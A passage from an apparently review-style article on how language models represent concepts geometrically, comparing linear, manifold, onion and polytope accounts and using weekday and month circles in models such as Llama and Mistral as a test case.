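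Centroids also lose information that matters. Adding up the rows treats all outputs alike, so a map that swaps two outputs has the same centroid as one that leaves them in place. The hypothesis also keeps directions but moves them from the space of activations to a space of local maps, where superposition and curvature could cause the same difficulties.

### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine regions and directions in one model. They fit a mixture of factor analysers, an older statistical method that describes a cloud of points as many overlapping blobs, each stretched along a few directions of its own:

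activation ≈ centre of region k + W_k · z

The columns of W_k are the directions for that region, and z measures how far the activation lies along each. Between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten directions each, were fitted to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In one region of Llama, the centre represented genres of fiction in general, and directions within it separated fantasy from television and detective stories.

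This answers part of the objection about missing parts, since activations in one region can differ along several directions. Broader concepts spread over neighbouring regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A curved surface could also produce this pattern, with each region covering a nearly flat patch of it.

Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark to test whether the pieces affect the model's answers. The benchmark changes one variable inside the model and checks whether the answers change accordingly. Three tasks concern a place's continent, language or country, and the fourth concerns the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is for distributed alignment search, which needs labelled examples.

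| Model | Task | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| | Multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

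Regions outscored sparse autoencoders on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 points. Some of that lead may come from fitting the regions to the benchmark's own training examples. On Llama's multiple-choice task, plain principal component analysis scored 74.3 percent, higher than either method.

A further test on Gemma separated the role of the region from that of directions within it. When only the centres of the regions were used, accuracy on the three geographical tasks hardly changed, but accuracy on multiple choice fell from 80 to 39 percent. An activation's region seems to be enough for facts about places, while the position of the correct answer depends on directions within a region, so one model can apparently use both kinds of code.

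Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each decomposition people could interpret. They counted 96 percent of the regional description as interpretable, weighted by size, and 29 percent for sparse autoencoders. This comparison is less convincing than the benchmark because each regional description has only two parts to label, and the labellers used different methods. They judged the offset within a region by comparing an activation with its neighbours, but judged autoencoder features against existing written descriptions.

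Steering by moving activations towards a region's centre scored roughly twice the median for sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third above it on Llama, except at one Llama layer. Prompting the model worked better, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method.

Shafran and colleagues fit these regions to where activations lie, without looking at what the later layers do with them, so the network's behaviour may not change at the boundary between two regions. Polytope walls and plateau edges, by contrast, come from the network's computation. Nobody has yet checked how closely the fitted boundaries match either.

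## Which observations would separate the accounts

Some disagreements between the four accounts are only about wording, because two accounts describe the same structure in different terms. No experiment can settle these disagreements, so they need to be set aside first.

### Same structure, different words

A circle is curved but lies in a flat plane, so it is compatible with a linear account that allows two-dimensional features. Within a single polytope the network is one affine map, and Black and colleagues write that there "the two views are identical". The linear and polytope accounts can therefore differ only about what happens when an activation crosses from one polytope into another.

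The overlap between the onion and linear accounts is harder to see. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the linear account as

activation = emb(C₁) + emb(C₂) + … + emb(Cₙ)

where C₁ to Cₙ are the concepts present in the input and emb gives each one a vector. An onion code fits this formula if "b in second place" counts as a concept whose vector is a tenth of the vector for b. Csordás and colleagues give the same sum for their own networks. Anyone who knows the tokens can rebuild the state by adding scaled token vectors and a remainder. Only the reverse step, from state to tokens, is non-linear, because each token has to come off before the next one is readable. The two accounts therefore agree about how the network writes the items and disagree about how anything can read them.

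Garg and colleagues also distinguish storing a feature linearly from reading it linearly. They leave open when a linear probe can read a feature that the network stores in some other way. One example is the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how a network responds to activations other than those that first suggested the shape, such as longer activations, sums of activations, and points between them.

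### What a claim about geometry has to specify

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the linear hypothesis is really a family of claims. In their view, a claim about a representation is complete only when it names four things:

- **The object**, such as a vector, a line, a plane or a probe.
- **The procedure** that produces the object, such as taking a mean difference.
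- **The property** that the researcher asserts of it, such as being perpendicular to another direction.
- **The changes of coordinates** that leave the claim true. Mathematicians call a suitable collection of such changes a group, hence the paper's title.

The last item matters because the numbers in an activation depend partly on arbitrary choices. Suppose an engineer doubles the first entry of every activation at one layer of a simple network and halves the weights that the next layer applies to that entry. The network's outputs stay the same. Any geometric property that differs between the two versions depends on the choice of weights, so it can't be a property of the function the network computes.

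Now take a steering vector (1, 1) and a probe (1, 1), which look identical. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so doubling the first entry turns it into (2, 1). The probe has to become (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same readings. Applied to the steering vector, it returns 1 + 1 = 2 before the change and 0.5·2 + 1·1 = 2 after it. But the two vectors are now 37 degrees apart. In general, if the change multiplies activations by an invertible matrix A, then

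steering vector v becomes A·v

probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀ·w

A probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both can be written as lists of numbers of the same length. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into steering vectors is consistent under every change of basis, except the rule that turns every probe into zero. Converting one into the other therefore requires choosing an inner product. Park and colleagues explicitly chose their causal inner product. Researchers who compute the cosine between a probe and a steering vector also choose one, usually without saying so.

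Inside attention heads, too, angles and lengths can change without affecting the model's output. A head scores a pair of positions by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key leaves all the scores, and therefore the output, unchanged. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) start at right angles, each with length 1.41. After the change they are (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which are 127 degrees apart and have length 1.12. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so entries have to change in pairs, but these changes can still alter angles and lengths.

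KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards keys according to their cosine similarity to one another, so it could discard the keys of different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring how much the attention scores change, on average, when one key replaces another. This measure gives the same answer in both versions.

Rescaling the queries and keys doesn't change the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out claims about angles there. A reasonable objection to the whole argument is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in those weights are facts about the model we have. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the claim then covers only those weights, and that anyone who wants to claim more should show that the angles recur across training runs, which researchers rarely do.

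The geometric object being tested can also change partway through a study. Arditi and colleagues added a vector to activations, an edit that depends on the vector's length. Separately, they removed each activation's component along that vector, which depends only on the line the vector spans. Both edits worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction, which is a stronger conclusion than either result supports.

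The structures that the four accounts describe survive any invertible linear change, but some of the evidence for them does not. Sums remain sums, flat walls stay flat, and a circle may become an ellipse but remains a closed curve in a plane. A token vector at a tenth of its original scale stays at a tenth, because a linear map stretches parallel vectors by the same factor. Such a change does not preserve the near-perpendicularity of features, or Modell and colleagues' match between length along a curve and distance in the concept. Black and colleagues' density of walls also depends on how distance is measured, because they divide by it.

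### Seven points on a circle

Suppose a concept has seven values and the network places them at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. A rival hypothesis is that each value has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, which would take seven dimensions. Linear probes could identify each value under either hypothesis, so their success would not tell the two apart.

If each point's own position is used as its probe, the reading for a point k steps away is cos(k × 51.4°), because neighbouring points are 51.4 degrees apart. The table also gives the distance from the centre to the midpoint of a straight line between two points.

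| Steps apart | Probe reading | Radius at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.22 |

A threshold of 0.8 isolates each of the seven points, so seven perfect linear probes fit into two dimensions. Finding such probes is therefore not evidence against a circle or for seven separate directions. Sarfati and colleagues write, "Separability does not require the data manifold to be flat."

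The points in between are more useful. If the seven points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight path between neighbours is 0.90 from the centre, close enough to the circle that the network may not respond differently. For points three steps apart, the midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. If the seven points instead lay in perpendicular directions, the midpoint would be 0.71 from the centre for every pair.

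These radii follow from the positions of the points, so measuring them adds no new evidence. The useful test is how the network behaves at those radii. Halfway between the first and third points, the probe for the second point reads 0.62 and the probes for the two ends each read 0.39. If later layers read the concept as these probes do, pushing the activation from the first value towards the third should produce the second value partway. If the seven values had separate directions instead, the probe for the second value would read zero at the halfway point and the probes for the two ends would each read 0.5.

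For points three steps apart, no probe's output exceeds 0.20 at the halfway point, so a straight push could lose the concept altogether. A push along the arc keeps the radius at 1 and passes through both intermediate values. A test for a circle should therefore compare the two paths for distant pairs, because a test on neighbours alone could easily find no difference even if the circle is real.

A third possibility is that the network has only seven states, arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful between them. The output would then jump from one value to the next along the arc. To check this, researchers also need natural inputs that should fall between two values.

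### What each account predicts

The table extends this reasoning to all four accounts. The linear column assumes Olah's version, in which features add and scale.

| Observation | Linear | Manifold | Onion | Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling a feature's vector | Same feature, different intensity | Leaves the shape, unless radius encodes intensity | Item moves to another place in the order | Same meaning until it enters another region |
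| Interpolating between two values | A mixture of both | Intermediate values along the curve, but not always along a straight line | Later items change on the way | Little change, then a jump |
| Natural inputs in between | Mixtures, where both features are present | Inputs with intermediate values | None, because sizes come in steps | Few near the boundaries |
| Adding features | Both present and unaltered | Works for separate concepts, but not for two values of one concept | Works only if the sizes stay well apart | Works until the sum enters another region |
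| Linear against non-linear probes | Linear does about as well | Linear can do well, but local probes turn along the curve | Only probes that remove items in turn do well | Linear does well only within a region |
| Mapping sensitivity | Special directions, the same everywhere | Special directions that turn along the curve | Small changes damage the smallest items first | Low inside a region, high at its edge |

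No row is decisive alone, partly because each account has versions that predict slightly different things. Some rows have already produced evidence.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a finding by Lindsey that removing a sparse autoencoder feature harms a model's performance much more than doubling it does. Both edits move the activation the same distance in opposite directions, so their effects would be about equal in size if later layers responded in proportion. Evidently they don't, which counts against the expectation that steering changes a model's behavior in proportion to the size of the edit. The finding doesn't refute Olah's version, which concerns how features combine in an activation, not how later layers respond.

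Under the onion account, interpolating between two sequences that differ only in their first token can change the second token along the way. In the two-symbol code from earlier, the sequence aa has the state (1.1, 0) and ba has the state (0.1, 1). The point a tenth of the way along the straight line from aa to ba is (1, 0.1), which is the state for ab. The second token thus changes from a to b and back again. If each position had its own subspace, the second token would stay the same throughout. This would be easy to test on the small GRUs.

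Sarfati and colleagues' curves for mean and spread don't simply add. The researchers mention a 2025 proposal, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, in which each concept is a convex region and an activation is a sum of points from such regions. This would cover directions, curves and regions in one formula, but it would be harder to test because the same activation can be split into such a sum in more than one way.

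Comparing probes works well on the GRUs. Linear probes recovered the whole sequence 1 percent of the time from networks with 64 units, 31 percent with 128, 89 percent with 256 and 99 percent with 1,024. The probes' accuracy changed as the networks' code changed, whereas the onion edit worked about equally well at every size.

Sensitivity maps have so far supported two accounts at once. Janiak and colleagues took a flat slice through three activations of OLMo-7B and coloured each point by which of the three activations' outputs its own output most resembled. Training turned a smooth gradient into solid patches with sharp borders, which an account based only on directions doesn't predict.

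Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, by contrast, found plateaus that privilege particular directions, with an exponent p above 2. The exponent matters because at p = 2 the response is a quadratic form, which can have no more special directions than the space has dimensions, and superposition needs many more. They kept the length of each activation fixed, so that length couldn't explain the result, and they checked the method on a toy model whose features they knew. In that model, p was above 2 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the direction rotated away from them. Plateaus and feature directions therefore seem to go together, and an experiment designed to choose between them may be misconceived.

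### A curve the comparison doesn't need

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the table is too coarse in treating each account as a description of a whole representation. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. Plots of principal components showed the numbers along a curve, as they expected from earlier work. They then tested which part of the curve the model uses.

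One experiment used a single direction that controls the comparison, found halfway through the model at the position of the first number. It swapped only the component along that direction between two runs and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If the component from a run on 60 goes into a run on 3, one coordinate belongs to 60 and the rest belong to 3, a combination that no number produces. The model's choice tended to follow the swapped coordinate.

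The activations encode the larger number's position in the prompt. Moving activations from a run on (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10) made the model answer 3. The swap had transferred "the first number is larger", and the model then copied whatever number was in first place.

The rest of the computation goes as follows. One attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the activation contains

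v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that need not space the numbers evenly. Swapping along the two directions separately worked nearly as well as swapping the whole plane, which Hindupur and colleagues take as evidence that the two numbers' contributions add. Since the directions are nearly perpendicular, the two procedures are almost the same, so some agreement was to be expected.

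Twelve neurons in two feed-forward blocks then do much of the comparing. In the earlier block, some neurons respond only when the numbers fall in a certain range, and others compare the numbers only within a range. Neurons in the later block combine these local results into an answer that holds for all the numbers tested. When the researchers froze the twelve neurons, swaps in the plane lost much of their effect.

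The manifold account therefore describes how the representations of the numbers are arranged, the linear account describes the information the comparison uses, and the first set of neurons works region by region, much as the polytope account would suggest. Character counting needs a curve because its response has to peak at a match, but deciding which of two numbers is larger needs only a quantity that keeps increasing, which a line provides. The same curve could serve both purposes, so a claim about how a feature is used has to specify the computation as well as the feature.

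Hindupur and colleagues claim only that changing these directions is sufficient to change the answer. The model might still reach the same result without them by another route. They also studied only one model and one operation, on numbers whose first digits differ. With three numbers, the same mechanism seemed to operate, but swaps rarely changed the final answer, so they relied on shifts in the model's scores for each possible answer.

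### How well each account has done so far

The accounts have also faced tests of very different severity.

| Account | Usual evidence | Controls | Rivals excluded | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Probes, steering, subspace swaps | Random labels, random directions | Seldom any | Many, including LLaMA-2 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Manifold | Plots and fitted curves, sometimes edits | Shuffled targets, held-out inputs | One joint code for all hidden processes, in small transformers | Small transformers, GPT-2 small, Claude 3.5 Haiku, open models of about 100 billion parameters |
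| Onion | Edits that must produce the whole correct sequence | Fixed scale, networks without feedback | Subspaces for positions and for pairs, at 48 and 64 units | GRUs of 48 to 1,024 units, one LSTM |
| Polytope | Wall counts, clusters, interpolation | Untrained networks, artificial activations | For plateaus, a response to overall size alone | InceptionV1, GPT-2, and plateaus in language models of up to 9 billion parameters |

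The table separates controls from rivals because a control shows that a result isn't due to chance or an overly flexible method, while excluding a rival shows that a different shape would have done worse. Guo and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues discuss, found that embeddings line up with attributes such as age and occupation more linearly than they do when the attributes are shuffled. This excludes chance, but a gently bent curve would probably pass the same test.

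The linear account has the broadest support and has faced the fewest rivals. Lee and colleagues list 11 papers that offer supporting examples and 6 that offer counterexamples, while nearly 40 assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool. A researcher who uses only linear methods can't know whether a non-linear one would have worked better.

The onion account has beaten two named rivals on the same networks, which few claims about linear features have had to do. But it has done so only in networks of 64 units or fewer, on one artificial task.

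The standard of evidence for the manifold account varies from paper to paper. The belief-state work predicted its shapes in advance, and the character-counting work showed by intervention that the model uses the curve. For many other curves, the only evidence is a plot, and after the Qwen result a plot should no longer count as evidence that a model uses the curvature in its computation. The polytope account has good controls, but some of its evidence, such as the clusters with single meanings, fits the rival accounts equally well.

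A fair comparison would test the rival edits on the same network, layer and inputs, with similar numbers of adjustable parameters, and score them on examples not used for fitting. Momeni and colleagues' comparison of spiral, onion and subspace edits comes closest, but it covers only one network.

### When rival edits both work

A fair comparison can still fail to separate the accounts. In the 1,024-unit GRUs, both kinds of subspace swap succeed 100 percent of the time and the onion edit succeeds 94 percent of the time, although the three edits assume different codes.

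The pair edit's success is uninformative. To replace a token, it copies everything the position edit would copy, plus the neighbouring tokens, so it has to work if the position edit does. The onion edit is not guaranteed to work, but it is flexible enough to imitate separate subspaces, so the evidence for separate subspaces comes from the gates and the linear probes instead.

The gap between 94 and 100 percent doesn't decide between the accounts either. Geiger and colleagues point out that if a network makes an occasional mistake, someone can always write an algorithm that includes the mistake and fits the network perfectly. That algorithm would probably be a worse explanation than the simple one, despite its better fit.

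A successful translation can attribute to a network a step it never performs. In the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched, a network might store only whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is. The second pair matches whenever those two values agree, so a researcher can compute "the second pair matches" from them, even though no part of the network computes it separately. To set that variable to false, the researcher would have to rewire the answer unit to output the opposite of the first check. If that edit is allowed, the network counts as implementing the algorithm that checks each pair in turn.

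Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations one allows, and if every translation is allowed, it nearly always does. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal notion of implementation, because the edits control the output as predicted. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs. For example, if a network learned a task on shapes and faces by checking whether the items in each pair match, it should also handle arrows, provided it can recognise whether two arrows match. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that locating the variables a model uses helps predict its behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

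The same idea could distinguish between the accounts of the GRUs. A researcher could fit the onion edit on the first six positions and apply it, unchanged, to the last three. In a true onion code, the scale should keep shrinking by the same rule, so the edit should still work. In the large networks, where different units freeze at different times, the edit should fail at the later positions.

Researchers can also make the two codes disagree, as the number swaps in Qwen did, and see which one the output follows. This works only if an edit can change one code without changing the other. If no such edit exists and both descriptions predict new inputs equally well, researchers have no evidence for preferring either and can use whichever is simpler for the task.

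## A test case: the circle of weekdays in language models

The circle of weekdays is the standard example of a feature that needs more than one dimension, and it is one of the most tested shapes in language models. Researchers have tested five claims about it, each of which could hold even if the next fails: that the circle exists, that it comes from the statistics of text, that models calculate with it, that moving along it changes answers in calendar order, and that points between two days mean something.

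### Finding the circle

After finding weekday and month circles in GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues repeated the search at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They got about 2,700 clusters from the sparse autoencoder's 65,536 directions and looked through about 2,000 of them by hand. The days and the months again formed circles in calendar order, and nothing else stood out as clearly. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

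To see whether models use the circles, they wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is". The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both circles but scores about what guessing would give (7 and 12), so having a circle is not enough to do calendar arithmetic.

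For the other two models, the researchers trained a probe to place each activation on a circle of radius 1, with the days at equal angles. They then edited the activation at the day's own token by moving its position on the circle to a new day and setting the rest to its average over all the prompts, in case the rest contained a second copy of the day. In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

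The edit also worked in the plane that the autoencoder had found in Mistral, which is reassuring because the autoencoder was trained without calendar labels. At layer 8, editing with the purpose-built probe put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.58 logits (the model's raw scores), and editing in the autoencoder's plane put it ahead by 2.01. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting them, the autoencoder's plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe gave none. They also tested 100 angles at radii from 0 to 2, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

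In these models, then, later layers read the day from a plane in the early-layer activations at the day's own token. But the main test would give the same result if the days were seven unrelated points in that plane, because each edit moves the activation to the point for one of the seven days. The test also provides little evidence about how the model computes Wednesday from Monday.

### A circle from word counts

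A network that never does arithmetic can also learn a calendar circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took Wikipedia text in chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded only which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk. They trained an autoencoder to compress each record to 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. The compression step adds up one learned vector for each word present, so every feature is a direction by construction.

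To reconstruct word i, the network computes

reading = |wᵢ|²·fᵢ + sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)·fⱼ over the other words + a constant

and replaces negative readings with zero. Here wᵢ is the word's vector, and fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The first term is the signal and the second is interference.

If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, some overlap between their vectors is useful, because "December" is then good evidence for "Christmas". This differs from Elhage and colleagues' account of superposition, in which interference is noise that the network has to filter out. The network benefits from placing words near the words they occur with. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the month vectors form a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they belong to. If a chunk of text mentions all twelve months, their contributions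 to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network's output doesn't wrongly include "Christmas".

The same thing happens with words unrelated to the calendar. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but in 81 percent of the held-out chunks that contained it, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction.

The circle depends on the network having few dimensions relative to the number of features. In a simpler experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The months in the Wikipedia network also stopped forming a circle as the number of dimensions grew.

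Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, instead encourages features to share dimensions, because giving each of d features its own full-length vector takes a total squared length of about d, while sharing m dimensions takes only m. Adding weight decay restored the clusters of related words in a network large enough to have mostly lost them.

This result makes the circle weaker evidence against one-dimensional features. The month circle in the autoencoder consists of twelve single directions, which a linear decoder can read with an R² of 0.98. Seven such directions in one plane would also score well on Engels and colleagues' test for irreducible features, which depends only on where the points lie. A circle therefore refutes the view that every feature is a single direction only if the network also uses the circle as one quantity.

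Prieto and colleagues draw a related distinction between presence-coding and value-coding features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as "this word is December". A value-coding feature is a number that a linear probe can read, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. Presence-coding features form a shape only when they are correlated and the network has too few dimensions for each to have its own. Neither condition is necessary for value-coding features, because plotting their values produces the shape.

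Their example of value coding is a network trained on modular addition, where every pair of numbers occurs together equally often. The network still arranges the numbers in circles, because it calculates with sines and cosines. When the researchers kept only the sines and cosines and averaged out the rest of the embedding, which made up more than 90 percent of its dimensions, accuracy stayed at 94 percent. When they removed the sines and cosines instead, accuracy fell to 3 percent. Another network, trained to judge whether one American city lies north-west of another, learned a map of the cities. Linear probes placed new cities on this map with an R² of 0.98.

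The two definitions overlap in practice. When the twelve months lie on a ring, linear classifiers can pick out each month, and a linear probe can also read the sine and cosine of each month's position. Researchers can't tell from decoding alone which kind of feature a ring is, so they have to find out how the network uses it.

### Why waves appear in word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically. They start with word embeddings, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The relevant statistic for words i and j is

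Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − Pᵢ·Pⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + Pᵢ·Pⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur together and Pᵢ·Pⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. Training makes the dot product of the two words' vectors approximate Mᵢⱼ.

The key assumption is that how strongly two months are associated depends only on how far apart they are. This symmetry makes each row of the table of Mᵢⱼ the row above shifted by one place, and the principal components of such a table are always waves.

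Four seasons are enough to see this. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. After subtracting the average vector, the principal components give these coordinates:

| Season | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Autumn | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The first two columns are waves that complete one cycle a year, and together they put the seasons around a circle. The third completes two cycles a year and is smaller. For real months, the association falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them. In that case, the size of the wave with n cycles a year is proportional to

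1 / √(1 + (πσn)²)

where σ measures how far the association reaches. Slow waves are the largest, so a plot of the top two components shows a clean circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in later components. Years don't wrap around, so the same theory gives an open curve for them.

Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and recorded activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Both matched the predicted circle of months. "May" was out of place in the embeddings because it is also a verb, but Gemma could use context to distinguish the two meanings. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry breaks down because so many articles discuss them. These kinks count in the theory's favour because it should fail exactly where the symmetry breaks down.

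They then changed the statistics so that every pair of months seemed to occur together only as often as chance would predict. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Other words still carried information about the order, since a word like "ski" occurs more with December than with August. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The theory also explains why the circle remained. The seasonal pattern gets stronger with every seasonal word in the vocabulary, while the change affects only the 144 entries for pairs of months.

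Both studies tested months, not weekdays. The argument probably applies to weekdays too, but their symmetry is less obvious because the weekend interrupts the week, and the year has no comparable break.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. They had looked for a rotation of six steps from August, which would be a natural method for a model that stores months in a circle.

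They located the calculation with distributed alignment search. Swapping the starting month at the last token of the prompt, just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, produced the predicted answer more than 95 percent of the time. Just after that block, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer itself now worked every time. That block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Weekdays, hours of the day and plain sums followed a similar pattern.

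The researchers then searched for circles and found one for the starting month at that month's token in many layers. At the last token, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had done the addition. This fits an earlier result from Mistral, where Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer at layer 25, and only after subtracting everything they could predict from the starting day and the number of days.

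A probe can miss a circle, so swaps between different tasks are better evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activation that holds the sum in prompts such as "6+8=" into prompts about months. The model then gave the matching month about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model never output a month. It output the sum more than 60 percent of the time, if one counts the odd cases where it produced 114 instead of 14.

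The swaps also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, even though both lead to September. The two sums share a position on a twelve-month circle, so the model can't have been storing only that position. The model gets some prompts wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (a sum of 30), but in 63 percent of swaps from such prompts, it had computed the right sum and failed to turn it into a month.

Circles do take part in the addition, but they follow the decimal system. The model represents a sum n by its position on several circles at once, at an angle of

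360° × n / T, for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100

On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, while the circle with T = 20 separates 14 from the other two. Probes for these circles, trained only on addition prompts, could also steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. But the researchers got a strong effect only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius, which suggests that the circles don't fully control the answer.

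Most of this computation happens in only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer 18 feed-forward block. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others in the block cut it only to 86 percent. The 16 neurons that matter for months and the 15 that matter for weekdays are all among these 28. The 28 neurons divide into groups, each of which writes to the circle for one value of T. Two of them handle odd and even, and without those two the model spreads probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

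In Prieto and colleagues' terms, the decimal circles are value-coding, because the model calculates with the positions on them. The month circle at the starting month's token may be only a set of labels that the model uses to look up the number 8. The interventions by Engels and colleagues are compatible with this, since changing a label would also change the answer.

The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. It also does not show how the model converts 14 to February. The answer's circle appears in the layers where that conversion could happen, so the circle may still play a part in it.

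### Steering along the ring

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the answer's circle at layer 28 of the same model. They gave the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

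They did the same with the model's output, treating it as a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists p and q was

distance = |√p − √q| / √2

where the square root applies to each entry. The outputs also form a ring, because when the model answers Friday, it gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

If the two curves match, days that are far apart along one should be far apart along the other. The table gives the correlation between distance along the output curve and two measures of distance between activations. The results for letters and ages come from similar questions whose answers lie on open curves.

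| Task | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Weekdays are the least informative row. If the days were evenly spaced on a flat circle in both spaces, straight-line distance would also give a correlation of 0.99, because seven points on a circle can only be one, two or three steps apart. So the gap between 0.99 and 0.89 must come from the real curves not being flat, evenly spaced circles. The advantage for ages is much harder to dismiss.

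Wurgaft and colleagues then moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's most probable answer passed through the days in between, in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated words. If the days lie on a ring, straight paths between distant days should fail this way. The outputs deviated from the output curve by an average of 0.34 along the activation curve and 0.93 along the straight line. The same test on months of the year gave 0.36 and 1.09.

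They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. They searched only 32 of the 64 dimensions in which they had fitted the curve, which probably improved the match.

The method also worked on a shape the model can't have learned from ordinary text. The prompt was a random walk over a 5-by-5 grid of arbitrary words. Llama's activations formed a curved sheet, and the researchers could move the model's predictions along the rows or columns separately.

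In another experiment, a small network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along the straight path blurred the car and then made it jump. These frames are better evidence than the distance correlation, 0.99 against 0.06, which is less impressive than it looks because the researchers calculated the "output" from distances between activations.

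For weekdays, though, both curves pass through only seven averages, and the fitting method filled in the rest. The orderly answers confirm the order of the days along the path, but the model may not use the points between them.

### Between the days

Engels and colleagues had already noticed that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase moved slightly towards Sunday and the late phrase towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring might represent time continuously.

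In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested this idea in several ways, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the activation of the weekday token around the ring at layer 2 and recorded the effect at the end of the sentence. Equal steps around the ring had unequal effects. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

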